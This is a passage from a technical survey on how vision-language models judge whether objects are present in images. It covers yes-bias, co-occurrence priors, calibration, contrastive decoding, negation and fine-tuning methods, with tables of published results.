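The solution is a TPR of roughly 18% and an FPR of 0.23%. Less demanding targets cost less:

| Correct approvals | TPR/FPR | TPR | FPR | Images generated per correct approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% (usual threshold) | 3.5 | 90% | 26% | 11 |
| 50% | 9 | 70% | 7.8% | 14 |
| 75% | 27 | 41% | 1.5% | 24 |
| 90% | 81 | 18% | 0.23% | about 55 |

At the strictest setting, the verifier rejects more than four fifths of the pictures that contain a fork. Better sensitivity would help much more than a better threshold. If d′ were 2.6, as it was for the same model with random absent objects, the TPR at the 90% target would be about 56%.

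These figures depend on the far ends of the bell curves, where real scores may behave differently. An FPR of 0.23% is about one false approval in 440 images, so an operator would need thousands of labelled images to confirm it. If even a few fork-like spoons got very high scores, the verifier would miss the target.

### Subtracting the answer to a blank image

*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced prior subtraction for text models. The method replaces the real text with something meaningless, such as "N/A", and records the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. Any preference among them must then come from the model or the prompt, so the method corrects for it by dividing the answer probabilities for real inputs by the recorded ones. It raised a 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic, without any examples, from 43.9% to 73.9%.

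The equivalent for a verifier is to ask "Is there a fork in the image?" about a blank image and subtract the resulting log-odds from those for the real image. Ideally, the blank-image log-odds measure both b and the question's prior, such as the expectation that people ask about a clock tower when there is one. They can't measure c, because a blank image has no plate, knife or napkin to suggest a fork.

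Suppose the blank image gives log-odds of +1. For the table without a fork, v + c + b was −2 + 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, so subtracting 1 gives −0.5 and corrects the answer to no. If a more elaborate table, also without a fork, raises c to 2.5, the sum is 1.5, and subtracting 1 leaves 0.5, so the answer is still yes. The method subtracts the same number for every picture when the question is about forks, so it amounts to setting a separate threshold for each question. That is useful when one verifier checks for many objects, but it can't change which of two dinner tables scores higher on the fork question.

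The uninformative input may also be biased. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which a text model decides whether one passage supports another. With "N/A" in place of both passages, the model leaned towards saying that one supported the other, perhaps because the two texts matched. A blank image has a similar problem, since "no" is the correct answer when the model is asked whether it contains a fork. If the model gives log-odds of −2 for that reason, subtracting them raises every score by 2 and makes the verifier more lenient. The choice of uninformative input also matters, since some leave a model with little preference and others make it default to yes.

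Khanmohammadi and colleagues instead use blank images to train a small network that estimates confidence from the VLM's internal vectors. When the VLM answers correctly, the training pushes the network to give higher confidence with the real image than with a blank one. Unlike a constant, the network can adjust its estimate for each image. But a blank image lacks both the fork and the table, so this comparison doesn't teach the network which of them the answer relied on.

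### Prompt ensembles for judges of generated images

Changing the wording of a question changes a VLM's score, so another approach is to combine several wordings. Slyman and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, asking it to choose the better of two generated images. They drew sets of 5, 10 or 20 instructions from a pool of 100 equivalent ones.

Their method sorts images into groups by visual similarity and learns how much weight each wording deserves in each group, using between 5 and 50 pairs for which people's preferences are known. An image can belong partly to several groups:

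p = sum over groups of (membership in the group × weighted average of the wordings' probabilities)

The training objective favours weights that make people's choices probable, with a second term that discourages putting all the weight on one wording. In one example, an instruction that casts the judge as a landscape artist received the most weight for pictures of fields and skies.

The main test used 14,400 pairs from HPSv2, a collection of human preferences. To calculate calibration error, the researchers grouped judgements by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. These are the results with 10 wordings and 20 labelled pairs:

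| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One random wording | 66.7% | 26.0 |
| Best single wording on the labelled pairs | 81.2% | 12.7 |
| Plain average of the wordings | 80.4% | 14.2 |
| Learned weights, the same for all images | 81.0% | 11.4 |
| Learned weights for each image group | 82.0% | 9.1 |

Most of the improvement came from not relying on one random wording, and a plain average over wordings achieves that without labels. The image groups mainly improved calibration. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores rank the pairs, was between 0.844 and 0.848 for the last four methods.

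In a second test, the judge compared images that matched the prompt equally well, so the ideal confidence was 50%. Its average confidence was 84% with a random wording and about 71% with the full method. The plain average came closest to the ideal, at 66%.

Neither test asked whether an object was present, and choosing between two images doesn't require a "yes" answer. For a yes/no verifier, averaging should reduce the part of b that varies with the wording. It would help much less with c, because every wording of the fork question refers to the same suggestive table.

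### CLOSE, a verifier for captions

Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, tested a calibrated verifier on object hallucination directly. It checks the objects that a VLM names while writing a caption:

1. When the caption names a new kind of object, the program separately asks the same VLM, "Is there a cup in this image?", and reads p(yes).
2. A small classifier also estimates the risk of hallucination from the VLM's internal vectors. It learns without human labels, from four signals such as how much those vectors change when a grey image replaces the real one.
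3. The program ranks both results against those of earlier objects and combines the ranks, giving p(yes) a weight of 70%.
4. If the object falls in the riskiest share, for example the riskiest 20%, the program deletes it, bans the word and lets the VLM continue.
5. A table of synonyms and misspellings catches the object if it reappears in another form. In one caption, "bowel" appeared after the program had banned "bowl".

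Wang and Lai used ranks because the models' probabilities are not on a common scale. Refusing 35% of the objects required a p(yes) threshold of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5 7B and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B, so a threshold of 0.8 would have very different effects on the two models.

The table shows results on 500 COCO images and excludes words that the scoring script miscounts, such as "orange" used as a colour. Each model's original captions named about 1,200 real objects.

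| Model and setting | Invented objects | Real objects lost |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, original captions | 422 | |
| p(yes) alone, refusing 20% | 204 | 76 |
| Full method, refusing 20% | 177 | 50 |
| Full method, refusing 50% | 13 | 412 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original captions | 313 | |
| p(yes) alone, refusing 20% | 84 | 58 |
| Full method, refusing 20% | 67 | 47 |
| Full method, refusing 35% | 14 | 189 |

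Most of these large reductions came from p(yes) alone. The strictest setting removed nearly all of LLaVA's hallucinated objects, but also a third of its real ones.

The errors that remained at the lenient setting matter most for a verifier. When asked separately, the models still answered yes for 38% to 56% of the objects they had invented, and the values of p(yes) for invented and real objects overlapped, so no threshold can separate them. Among objects with similar values of p(yes), p(yes) alone ranked a random real object above a random invented one 50% to 77% of the time. Adding the internal vectors helped somewhat, raising this to 65% to 86%.

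*TruthLens* (Wu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for captions from three VLMs. A linear classifier using the final layer's internal vectors separated real from invented objects much better than the probabilities of the object words did. A word's probability in a caption also reflects style and grammar, so it is a poorer signal than p(yes). Still, both papers suggest that the models compute some useful information that recalibrating their output can't recover.

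CLOSE can't be applied unchanged to generated images. It acts only when a caption names an object, so it doesn't change answers on POPE. Its threshold also sets the share of refusals, not the error rate. For example, a rule that rejects the worst 20% of images approves the other 80%. If only 10% of the images contain a fork, at most one approval in eight can be correct.

### Contrastive decoding

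Contrastive decoding tries to correct each picture individually. The model answers once from the real input and once from a degraded version, and the program exaggerates the difference:

L_new = L + α × (L − L_degraded)

The strength α is usually 1. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) degrades the input by adding noise to the image. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the image tokens that received little attention in the early layers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method (ICD) that leaves the image unchanged and adds a misleading role to the prompt, such as "You are a confused object detector". ICD raised InstructBLIP's accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions from 75.8% to 80.9%.

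The idea is that a degraded input leaves the model with little except its expectations, so subtracting its answer to that input should remove them. The additive model shows when this would work. For the table without a fork, L is 0.5. Suppose noise hides the details but leaves a recognisable dinner table. The evidence v rises from −2 to 0 because the fork's absence is no longer visible, while c and b stay the same. L_degraded is then 2.5, and L_new is 0.5 + (0.5 − 2.5) = −1.5, which gives the correct answer, no.

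Now suppose the noise destroys the scene as well, and the model detects neither a fork nor a table. If v stays at −2 and c drops to 0, L_degraded is −1, and L_new is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The probability of the false yes rises from 0.62 to 0.88 because the method counts the co-occurrence prior twice. In both cases b cancels out of the difference and keeps its original weight, so contrastive decoding doesn't remove a fixed preference for yes.

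### What produced the gains?

Yin and colleagues found that the degraded inputs mostly led to the answer no. When given VCD's noisy images, LLaVA-1.5 7B answered yes to only 28.2% of the questions in POPE's random version. They argue that noise makes the model overlook objects. In one example, it counted four uncut fruits in a clear picture, then three, two and none as the noise increased. Subtracting an answer that leans towards no pushes the final answer towards yes.

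Whether VCD improved accuracy depended on the model's initial yes-rate. On the random version with COCO images, where that rate was below the share of yes labels in POPE, VCD raised the yes-rate from 39.2% to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the adversarial version with GQA images, where the model already leaned towards yes, VCD raised the yes-rate from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. The implied d′ fell from about 2.7 to 2.5 on the first set and stayed at about 1.8 on the second.

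To test the explanation, Yin and colleagues built two sham methods that only encourage yes. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no are close. The FPRs in this table follow from the published accuracies and yes-rates for LLaVA-1.5 7B on COCO images:

| Method | Accuracy, random | FPR, random | Accuracy, adversarial | FPR, adversarial |
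|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.1% | 2.1% | 83.6% | 9.0% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 7.8% | 81.9% | 21.2% |
| SID | 87.9% | 4.5% | 82.3% | 15.6% |
| Sham: added prompt | 87.6% | 2.6% | 83.7% | 10.3% |
| Sham: yes to close calls | 89.6% | 4.6% | 83.6% | 16.5% |

The sham method that says yes to close calls beat VCD on both versions. VCD could make a verifier worse even where accuracy rose. If the correct answer were yes for 10% of questions, the error rates on the random version imply that VCD would lower the share of approvals that are correct from 80% to 55%.

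Yin and colleagues identified a second source of apparent gains. Many papers sample answers according to their probability, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 8.8% will sometimes answer "yes". Contrastive methods usually include a rule that discards any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. If "no" has a probability of 91.2%, the cut-off is 9.12%, and the rule discards "yes". The model then always gives its most likely answer, as it would under greedy decoding.

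For LLaVA-1.5 7B on GQA's adversarial questions, this rule alone raised accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3%, and VCD with the rule reached 76.4%. On COCO's random questions, the rule accounted for only 1.8 points of VCD's 4.2-point gain, so the shift towards yes probably produced much of the rest. A verifier that uses p(yes) directly would not benefit from the rule.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, measured how VCD shifted LLaVA-1.5 7B's answers to individual questions. VCD moved 96.5% of the model's false yeses further towards yes. The average shift in log-odds was +3.32 for false yeses and +3.60 for correct ones, so it hardly depended on whether the object was there.

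They then replaced the correction with a single constant for all 9,000 questions. The best constant gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tested. They picked the constant by its score on POPE, which may slightly overstate its accuracy, but tuning one number leaves little room for overfitting. For yes/no questions, these contrastive methods were therefore no better than a well-chosen threshold.

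SID is a less clear case. It shifted false yeses by +1.61 on average and correct ones by +3.11. Both shifts are in the wrong direction for a strict verifier, but a higher threshold could offset them and keep the difference of 1.5 between the two groups. That difference may only repeat information already in the original score, though, since correct yeses tend to start with higher scores.

### Have newer methods answered the critique?

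Research has only partly answered this question. Shifting a model's answers towards yes raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, so a method that raises one and lowers the other must be doing something other than shifting answers. Some newer methods do this, but switching from random sampling to greedy decoding can produce the same pattern.

Tong, Xia and Zhou (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding*, contrast answers based on the last and first layers of the image encoder. On POPE's random version with COCO images, this raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy from 83.2% to 85.8% and improved both precision and recall. But they sampled the answers, and Yin and colleagues got 87.1% from the same model with plain greedy decoding, which is higher than either figure.

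Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, accept much of the critique but argue that contrastive methods differ from one another. In their yes/no test, VCD and SID raised both the TPR and the FPR. AvisC, which alters the image's internal representation, raised the TPR from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered the FPR from 8.1% to 7.0%, but the implied d′ rose only from about 2.05 to 2.18. Bendre and colleagues' counts for plain greedy decoding imply a TPR of 77% and an FPR of 6%, both slightly better than AvisC's, although the two test setups may differ.

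To avoid yes-bias, Chen and colleagues also gave the models five objects to choose from. The wrong options included objects that usually appear with those in the picture. LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy was 71.1% without contrast, 69.2% with VCD, 81.5% with SID and 83.1% with AvisC. AvisC increased the real object's lead over the absent ones in 98.3% of the images, and VCD in 41.6%. This is the best evidence that some contrasts carry information about the image. However, the answers were sampled, so part of the accuracy gain could come from making the model's top-ranked answer more likely. The test also doesn't show that the contrasts help with yes/no questions.

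The design closest to what the additive model requires is positive-and-negative decoding, from Jiang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion*. A separate model finds the parts of the image that are relevant to the question. The positive version of the image strengthens those parts, and the negative version replaces only them with noise, leaving the rest of the scene in place. The scores combine as:

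L_new = L + α × L_positive − γ × L_negative

The plate and knife can remain in the negative version, so subtracting it could remove some of c instead of counting it twice. For LLaVA-1.5 7B on the adversarial questions, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 84.0% and recall from 72.1% to 77.4%, while the FPR fell from 15% to 8% or 9%, depending on which published figures we use. Strengthening the evidence without subtracting the negative version gave 83.1% accuracy, so the subtraction added only 0.9 percentage points.

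Like the others, this comparison starts from a low baseline. The original model's accuracy of 78.5% is well below the 83.6% that Yin and colleagues measured with greedy decoding. Their unmodified model had a TPR of 76.2% and an FPR of 9.0%, almost the same as Jiang and colleagues' improved model. Some of the other published figures are inconsistent. On the random version, the original model's precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 90% on a balanced test, but the paper lists 83.0%. The gain was small for the newer Qwen3-VL-2B, whose accuracy rose from 86.5% to 87.3%. Its FPR fell by about two points and its TPR by less than one. A slightly stricter threshold would explain nearly all of that change.

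*Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) needs no degraded input and starts from the observation that models' yes-rates are unbalanced. But the sham methods show that a more balanced yes-rate can raise accuracy without making a model better at recognising absent objects. Bendre and colleagues recommend testing new methods against greedy decoding and against adjustments that use no information about the image. For a verifier, comparing true-positive rates at the same low false-positive rate would also help, because a method couldn't then score well just by making the model say yes more often.

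## Do contrastive questions and counterexamples help?

Contrastive questions (each asked together with its opposite or a rival) and counterexamples (training items in which the answer the scene suggests is wrong) both help. But many of them mainly remove the model's fixed preference for yes, which a well-chosen threshold also removes. The co-occurrence prior, the tendency to say yes to objects that usually appear in similar scenes, is harder to remove because it depends on the picture rather than the wording of the question.

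### Three contrasts on one dinner table

The additive model of the answer, v + c + b, predicts which terms each kind of contrast can cancel. Three pictures with invented values illustrate this. The plain table without a fork has v = −2, c = 1.5 and b = 1, as before. The elaborate table, also without a fork, raises c to 2.5. Adding a clearly visible fork to the plain table raises v to +2.

The first contrast adds the opposite question, "Is the fork missing from the image?", for which the log-odds of yes are −v − c + b. Half the difference between the two answers is:

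½ × [(v + c + b) − (−v − c + b)] = v + c

The second contrastive question is "Is there a fork or a spoon?" Neither answer is "yes", so b does not affect the score, which is v + c for the fork minus v + c for the spoon. Suppose none of the pictures contains a spoon, so v = −2 for the spoon, and the scene's pull towards a spoon (c) is 1 on the plain table and 1.5 on the elaborate one.

The third contrast repeats the original question on a copy of the picture in which a black patch covers the place where the fork would lie. The patch hides the direct evidence, so v becomes 0, while the plate, the knife and the question stay the same:

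(v + c + b) − (0 + c + b) = v

| Score (above zero means "yes" or "fork") | Plain table, no fork | Elaborate table, no fork | Plain table with a fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question alone | +0.5 | +1.5 | +4.5 |
| Question and its opposite | −0.5 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Fork or spoon | +0.5 | +1.0 | +4.5 |
| Real picture minus masked copy | −2.0 | −2.0 | +2.0 |

Only the masked copy gives the right answer for all three pictures. Asking the opposite question corrects the answer for the plain table, where b caused the error, but not for the elaborate one. Offering a choice gives the wrong answer for both tables that have no fork, because the model must name something and a fork is the likelier object.

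### The opposite question in practice

Han and colleagues built the first contrast into PN-VQA (positive-negative visual question answering), their method for scoring generated images. It gives the VLM the prompt and then asks, "Is the answer to {question} in this image {a}?", once with the expected answer in place of {a} and once with the other one. If P_T and P_F are the probabilities of "yes" to these two versions, the score for one element of the prompt is:

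S = (P_T + 1 − P_F) / 2

For the plain table without a fork, P_T is 0.62 and P_F is 0.82, so S is 0.40 and the picture fails. Because the formula averages probabilities rather than log-odds, b doesn't cancel completely. If x is v + c and σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, S equals ½ × [σ(x + b) + σ(x − b)]. This is one half when x is zero, whatever b is, so b can't move a picture's score from one side of one half to the other. But a large b brings the scores closer together. With b = 5, x values of +1 and −1 give scores of 0.508 and 0.492, a difference that would hardly affect an average over several elements.

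Han and colleagues tested the parts of the method with Qwen2-VL, measuring the Spearman correlation between the scores and people's overall ratings. The correlation was 0.541 with the positive version alone, 0.556 with the negative version alone, and 0.575 with both. Leaving out the prompt lowered the full method's correlation to 0.558. Combining the two versions gives a real but small gain, some of which may come from averaging two noisy answers.

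Their accuracy figures for single elements are more relevant to a verifier. They compared PN-VQA with VQ2, an older question-based score, using the threshold that gave each the highest accuracy. PN-VQA was 1.2 points more accurate with one VLM, 0.3 points more accurate with another and 1.4 points less accurate with a third. The additive model predicts roughly this result, because tuning the threshold already removes b, so asking the opposite question should help little. They didn't report how many wrong images each method approved.

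A program can also use the two answers as a consistency check, approving a picture only if the model says yes to the fork and no to its absence. The first condition requires v + c to be above −b, and the second requires it to be above b. Together they require:

v + c > |b|

With b = 1, this rule rejects both the elaborate table and a plain table with a half-hidden fork whose v is −1, because v + c is 0.5 for each. The check therefore amounts to a stricter threshold, and it becomes stricter the more the model leans toward either answer. It is still useful in a test meant to deny credit to a model that always gives the same answer. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) applies a version of it to comparisons of two figures. The model must judge four statements: that A matches B, that A differs from B, and the same two with A and B swapped. It gets credit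 only if all four judgements are right, so a constant yes scores zero and guessing scores 6.25%.

### When the model overlooks the negation

Contrastive questioning assumes that the model understands the opposite question. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 7,379 two-choice questions. GPT-4o created them by negating existing questions, as in "Who did not write this book?", which swapped the right and wrong options. Across 20 VLMs, accuracy averaged 29.7 percentage points lower on the negated questions than on the originals. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%. People scored 89% on a sample of 100 questions, and most of their errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge.

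The models answered with a letter, so a preference for "yes" can't explain the drop. A model that always ignored the "not" would pick the wrong option whenever it would have answered the original question correctly, which would give Qwen2-VL-72B a score of 7.8%. Its actual score is consistent with ignoring the "not" about 23% of the time and otherwise doing as well as before. One likely reason is too little training on negation, since only 1.1% of the conversations in LLaVA's fine-tuning data contain the word "not".

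In some model families, accuracy on the negative questions first fell as the models grew and rose again only in the largest. According to *NegVQA*, this happens because a medium-sized model answers the underlying question better than a small one but still overlooks the "not", so it picks the wrong option more often.

If the model overlooked "missing" when checking the table with a fork, its second answer would be the same as its first. Both log-odds would be 4.5, so half their difference would be 0 instead of 3.5. PN-VQA would give exactly 0.5, and the consistency check would reject the picture because the model said yes twice. If a verifier overlooked "missing" as often as Qwen2-VL-72B seems to overlook "not", the consistency check would reject about 23% of the good pictures. The opposite question would then reduce false approvals partly by making the verifier miss objects that are present.

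Newer small models still have this problem. In *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026) measured 70.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 51.0% for Qwen3-VL-2B on NegVQA, where guessing scores 50%. They also wrote a test of implicit negation, which doesn't use "not", "no" or "without". The fork question with "missing" is an example of implicit negation. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.5% on that test and GPT-4o scored 56.6%.

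An obvious remedy is to tell the model to drop the negation, answer the positive question and then switch to the other option. This helped both InternVL3 models that Cai and colleagues tried, but it lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's score from 51.0% to 29.8%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often answered the positive question and left out the switch. Their own method reduces a question to a pattern such as "Which X is not Y?", has the VLM write one sentence of advice from similar examples, and puts it before the question. This worked better, raising InternVL3-8B from 65.1% to 79.1% and Qwen3-VL-8B from 70.6% to 75.5%.

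A program could avoid negation by asking only whether there is a fork and reversing the answer itself, but b would not cancel, because "yes" would mean both times that the fork is present.

### Comparing the picture with the prompt

Sometimes "no" is the right answer because the prompt asks for something to be absent. Methods that always expect a yes, such as DSG, mark down a correct picture of "a dinner table without a fork". Ramos, Godinho Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, replaced the fixed yes with an answer that the model derives from the prompt:

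1. A VLM writes positively worded yes/no questions about the details in the prompt.
2. It answers each question from the image, giving probabilities p_v for yes and n_v for no.
3. It answers the same question from the prompt alone, giving p_t and n_t.
4. The score for the question is the chance that the two answers agree, p_t × p_v + n_t × n_v.
5. The program averages these scores, giving more weight to questions that the prompt settles clearly, and then averages the result with VQAScore's single question about the whole prompt.

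They tested it on NegBench, from *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), where the task is to choose the right caption out of four. One correct caption reads, "A person is present in this image, but there's no fork." Guessing scores 25%. The other three columns in this table are Spearman correlations with human ratings of generated images, and the VLM is Qwen3.5-27B throughout:

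| Score | NegBench | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split questions, always expecting yes | 19.1% | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 |
| Split questions, agreement rule | 88.3% | 0.671 | 0.763 | 0.612 |
| VQAScore | 84.7% | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 |
| Full DEPICT | 86.9% | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 |

The rise from 19% to 88% is large mainly because the first method handles negation so poorly. VQAScore already reaches 85%. The agreement rule helps smaller models more. With Qwen3-VL-4B, when the right caption was purely negative, VQAScore chose it 50% of the time and the agreement rule 81%. The rule mostly uses positive questions about the image and takes the negation from the prompt's answer, which is a good way to avoid the problem that *NegVQA* found. Answers from the prompt were reliable, and for captions with a negation, 97.6% of them matched what the caption said about the object.

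But the rule changes almost nothing for a verifier of ordinary prompts. If the prompt asks for a fork, p_t is close to 1, so the agreement score is about p_v. The table without a fork still gets 0.62, and b and c are unchanged. Ramos and colleagues found that the prompt implied a no for at most 4% of questions on every benchmark except NegBench. The improvement on GenAI-Bench probably comes largely from its prompts with negation, where the scores that always expect yes had a correlation of only 0.06.

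When the prompt does exclude a fork, yes-bias and the co-occurrence prior lower the scores of correct pictures. A correct picture of a table without a fork gets an agreement score of about 0.38, because the model is still biased towards answering that a fork is present. In one published failure of this kind, the answer from the prompt was correctly that there should be no bottle, but the answer from the image gave a bottle a probability of about 0.7, and DEPICT ranked the correct caption third of four.

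Both answers also come from the same model. If the model tends to predict a fork on any dinner table, that tendency can raise both p_v and p_t, making a hallucination look like agreement. Ramos and colleagues suggest using a different model for each answer.

Some evidence from captions supports using a second model. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) had VLMs score sentences from captions that people had checked for errors. It measured AUROC, the chance, as a percentage, that a random correct sentence scores above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 50. On GPT-5's captions, Gemini-3-Pro reached 75.8 and GPT-5 itself 69.8. On Gemini-3-Pro's captions, GPT-5 reached 60.4 and Gemini-3-Pro itself 54.2. Each model was worse than the other at finding its own errors, as expected if a model makes the same mistake when it writes and when it checks. The low scores on Gemini-3-Pro's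 captions also show that a second model may miss most of the errors that remain.

### Choices and masked copies

Asking the model to choose between an object and a rival works best when the rival is in the picture. If the plain table has a spoon and no fork, the spoon's v is +2, and the answer to "Is there a fork or a spoon?" favours the spoon by 3.5. The question is therefore a good check for look-alikes, but it fails when the picture contains both objects or neither. Adding "or neither" lets the model reject both objects, but it may choose that option too rarely for the same reason that it says no too rarely. In *MissingBench-Verified*, models often failed to choose "not visible" for missing parts. The model may also prefer whichever option comes first, which the program can cancel by asking in both orders.

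Masking is more promising in theory because it uses only the difference as the score. Contrastive decoding adds a difference to the original score, so b and part of c remain. *Contrastive Region Guidance* (2024) uses blacked-out regions in a related way, to make a model rely more on chosen parts of an image. With LLaVA-1.6-34B, masking each relevant object separately worked better than covering them all with one mask. Masks that followed an object's outline worked less well than boxes, possibly because the model could still recognise the shape. A fork-shaped black patch would leave v above zero in the masked copy, so the subtraction would remove some of the evidence for a real fork.

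The program must also decide where to put the mask. If the fork is present, a detector can supply a box, but if the fork is absent, there is nothing to cover. The program could mask the most likely place, such as the space to the left of the plate, or try several places and keep the largest difference. Trying more places makes a large difference more likely to occur by chance, so the threshold would have to be higher.

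Filling the region with background instead of black avoids the odd patch, but the threshold should then be about 2 instead of 0. If a fork was there, v drops from +2 to −2, a difference of 4. If the region was empty, nothing changes and the difference is 0. The filling can fail, so *Behind the Magic, MERLIM* (2023), a benchmark that removes objects this way, includes two automatic checks. An object detector must not find a box that overlaps the removed object's box by more than 0.7 (the shared area divided by the total area the boxes cover), and the overall image features must stay similar. The first check is lenient, because a detected remnant with an overlap of 0.6 would pass.

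The comparison has to use the scores rather than the yes/no answers. In Moon and colleagues' photographs, LLaVA-1.5 7B switched from yes to no for only a third of the removed objects, so a verifier that required the answer to change would reject about two thirds of the good pictures. Even a perfect subtraction leaves v, which a fork-like smear can raise. A generator searching for a high score could still gain by drawing the smear, though no longer by adding knives and napkins.

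None of these studies measures how many false approvals a masked comparison prevents on generated images, so its advantage is still only a prediction from the additive model.

### Asking where the object is

A related check is to have the judge locate the object before it answers. *Mixture-of-Visual-Thoughts* (2025) includes an example from POPE in which a model reasoning in words found no car in a street scene with a double-decker bus. When the model reasoned by location, it gave coordinates for a tiny car and correctly answered yes. This is only one example, and the error corrected was a missed object rather than a false yes.

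"Where is the fork?" assumes that there is one, and the models in *PVFH-Bench* often accepted such an assumption about a look-alike, so "Find the fork, or say that there is none" is safer. Asking for a location helps mainly because the program can check the answer, for example by cropping the image to the claimed box and asking again. For the plain table without a fork, the crop excludes most of the table, so c might fall from 1.5 to 0.3, and the log-odds would become −2 + 0.3 + 1 = −0.7. This resembles the repair to the 4:45 clock, which used a separate question about each hand.

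An object detector can provide a second check without using the VLM's language model, but the two can still make the same mistakes. In Bhatnagar's figures for generated images, 11.0% of the wrong images that a VLM had picked passed both Qwen3-VL-8B and the detector. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 4.7% would have passed both.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | Correct approvals at a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
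| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.0% | 34.7% | 41% |
| Object detector | 78.9% | 13.6% | 59% |
| Both must approve | 77.9% | 11.0% | 64% |

Requiring an image to pass both the VLM and the detector works much better than using the VLM alone, but most of the improvement comes from the detector. The pair also rejects 22% of the correct images, compared with 5% for the VLM alone. In addition, the detector must be able to recognize the object in question, which is a problem for unusual requests.

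### Training on counterexamples

The other approach is to change the model, and two datasets from 2023 set the pattern. LRV-Instruction mixed ordinary instructions with ones about things missing from the image, and CIEM used a language model to write contrasting questions and answers from captions. What a model can learn from such data depends on which absent objects are chosen. A model can reject a giraffe at a dinner table from the scene alone, so questions like that mostly lower b. But it can learn to reject an absent fork at a laid table only by relying less on c or more on v.

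Esmaeilkhani and Latecki fine-tuned two models on about 160,000 questions about COCO photographs, with two yeses and two noes for each photograph. They did this once with ordinary training and once with their added objective, which ties each part of the image to the word for what it shows. The test was POPE's popular version:

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the added objective |
|---|---|---|---|
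| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 86.2% | 90.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.8% | 90.5% | 93.9% |

They report accuracy but neither the yes-rate nor the number of missed objects. Signal detection theory can still partly show whether the models got better at telling present objects from absent ones. On a balanced test, no threshold can give an accuracy above Φ(d′/2), where Φ gives the proportion of the standard bell curve that lies below a given point. In Chan and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 7B had a d′ of about 2.4 on this version, which limits its accuracy to about 88%. An accuracy of 92.4% requires a d′ of at least 2.9, so a better threshold can't be the whole explanation.

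A change in threshold alone could explain nearly all of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy gain. Hong and Quan measured a yes-rate of 38% for this model on the popular version. Combined with the starting accuracy of 86.8%, that implies a TPR of about 75%, an FPR of about 1% and a d′ of 2.9, which would allow 93% accuracy at the best threshold. This is a rough estimate because the yes-rate and the starting accuracy come from different studies. If it is right, the training may have worked mainly by making the model say yes more often, and false approvals may have risen.

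Label errors complicate both results. Neuhaus and Hein found that about 6% of the labels in the popular version are plainly wrong, so a judge that was always right about the image would score at most 94%, even if every ambiguous label matched its answer. A score of 93.9% suggests that the model also learned the annotators' habits, such as calling parsley broccoli, from COCO's training labels. When Esmaeilkhani and Latecki trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on finding described objects in images, without POPE-style questions, it scored 86.3% with ordinary training and 87.9% with the added objective.

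Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, trained on near-miss pairs instead. They took 30,000 instructions with correct answers and had GPT-4o edit each answer so that it became wrong but kept its length and style. "There are four planes visible in the image" became "There are six planes". For yes/no questions, the edit reversed the answer, and they included equal numbers of correct yeses and noes. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. For each pair it minimises

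−log σ(α × [m_new − m_old])

where m is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the edited one, before (old) and after (new) training, and α sets the strength. Making every yes less likely by the same amount would help on half of the yes/no pairs and hurt equally on the other half. The balanced pairs therefore give the model no direct reason to change b.

Its answers changed anyway. On NaturalBench, where the yes/no questions have equal numbers of each answer, the original models favoured yes. After training, they tended to say no more often than yes, most clearly in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. These are the scores for five of the six models, where CV-Bench is a multiple-choice test of counting and spatial relations:

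| Model | NaturalBench | POPE | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 12.7 → 14.5 | 85.9 → 85.4 | 62.1 → 62.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 14.9 → 18.2 | 86.0 → 86.3 | 62.5 → 64.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 24.3 → 25.7 | 86.5 → 88.3 | 66.5 → 69.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.8 → 32.5 | 87.3 → 87.3 | 75.7 → 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.0 → 32.8 | 86.3 → 86.9 | 80.1 → 81.1 |

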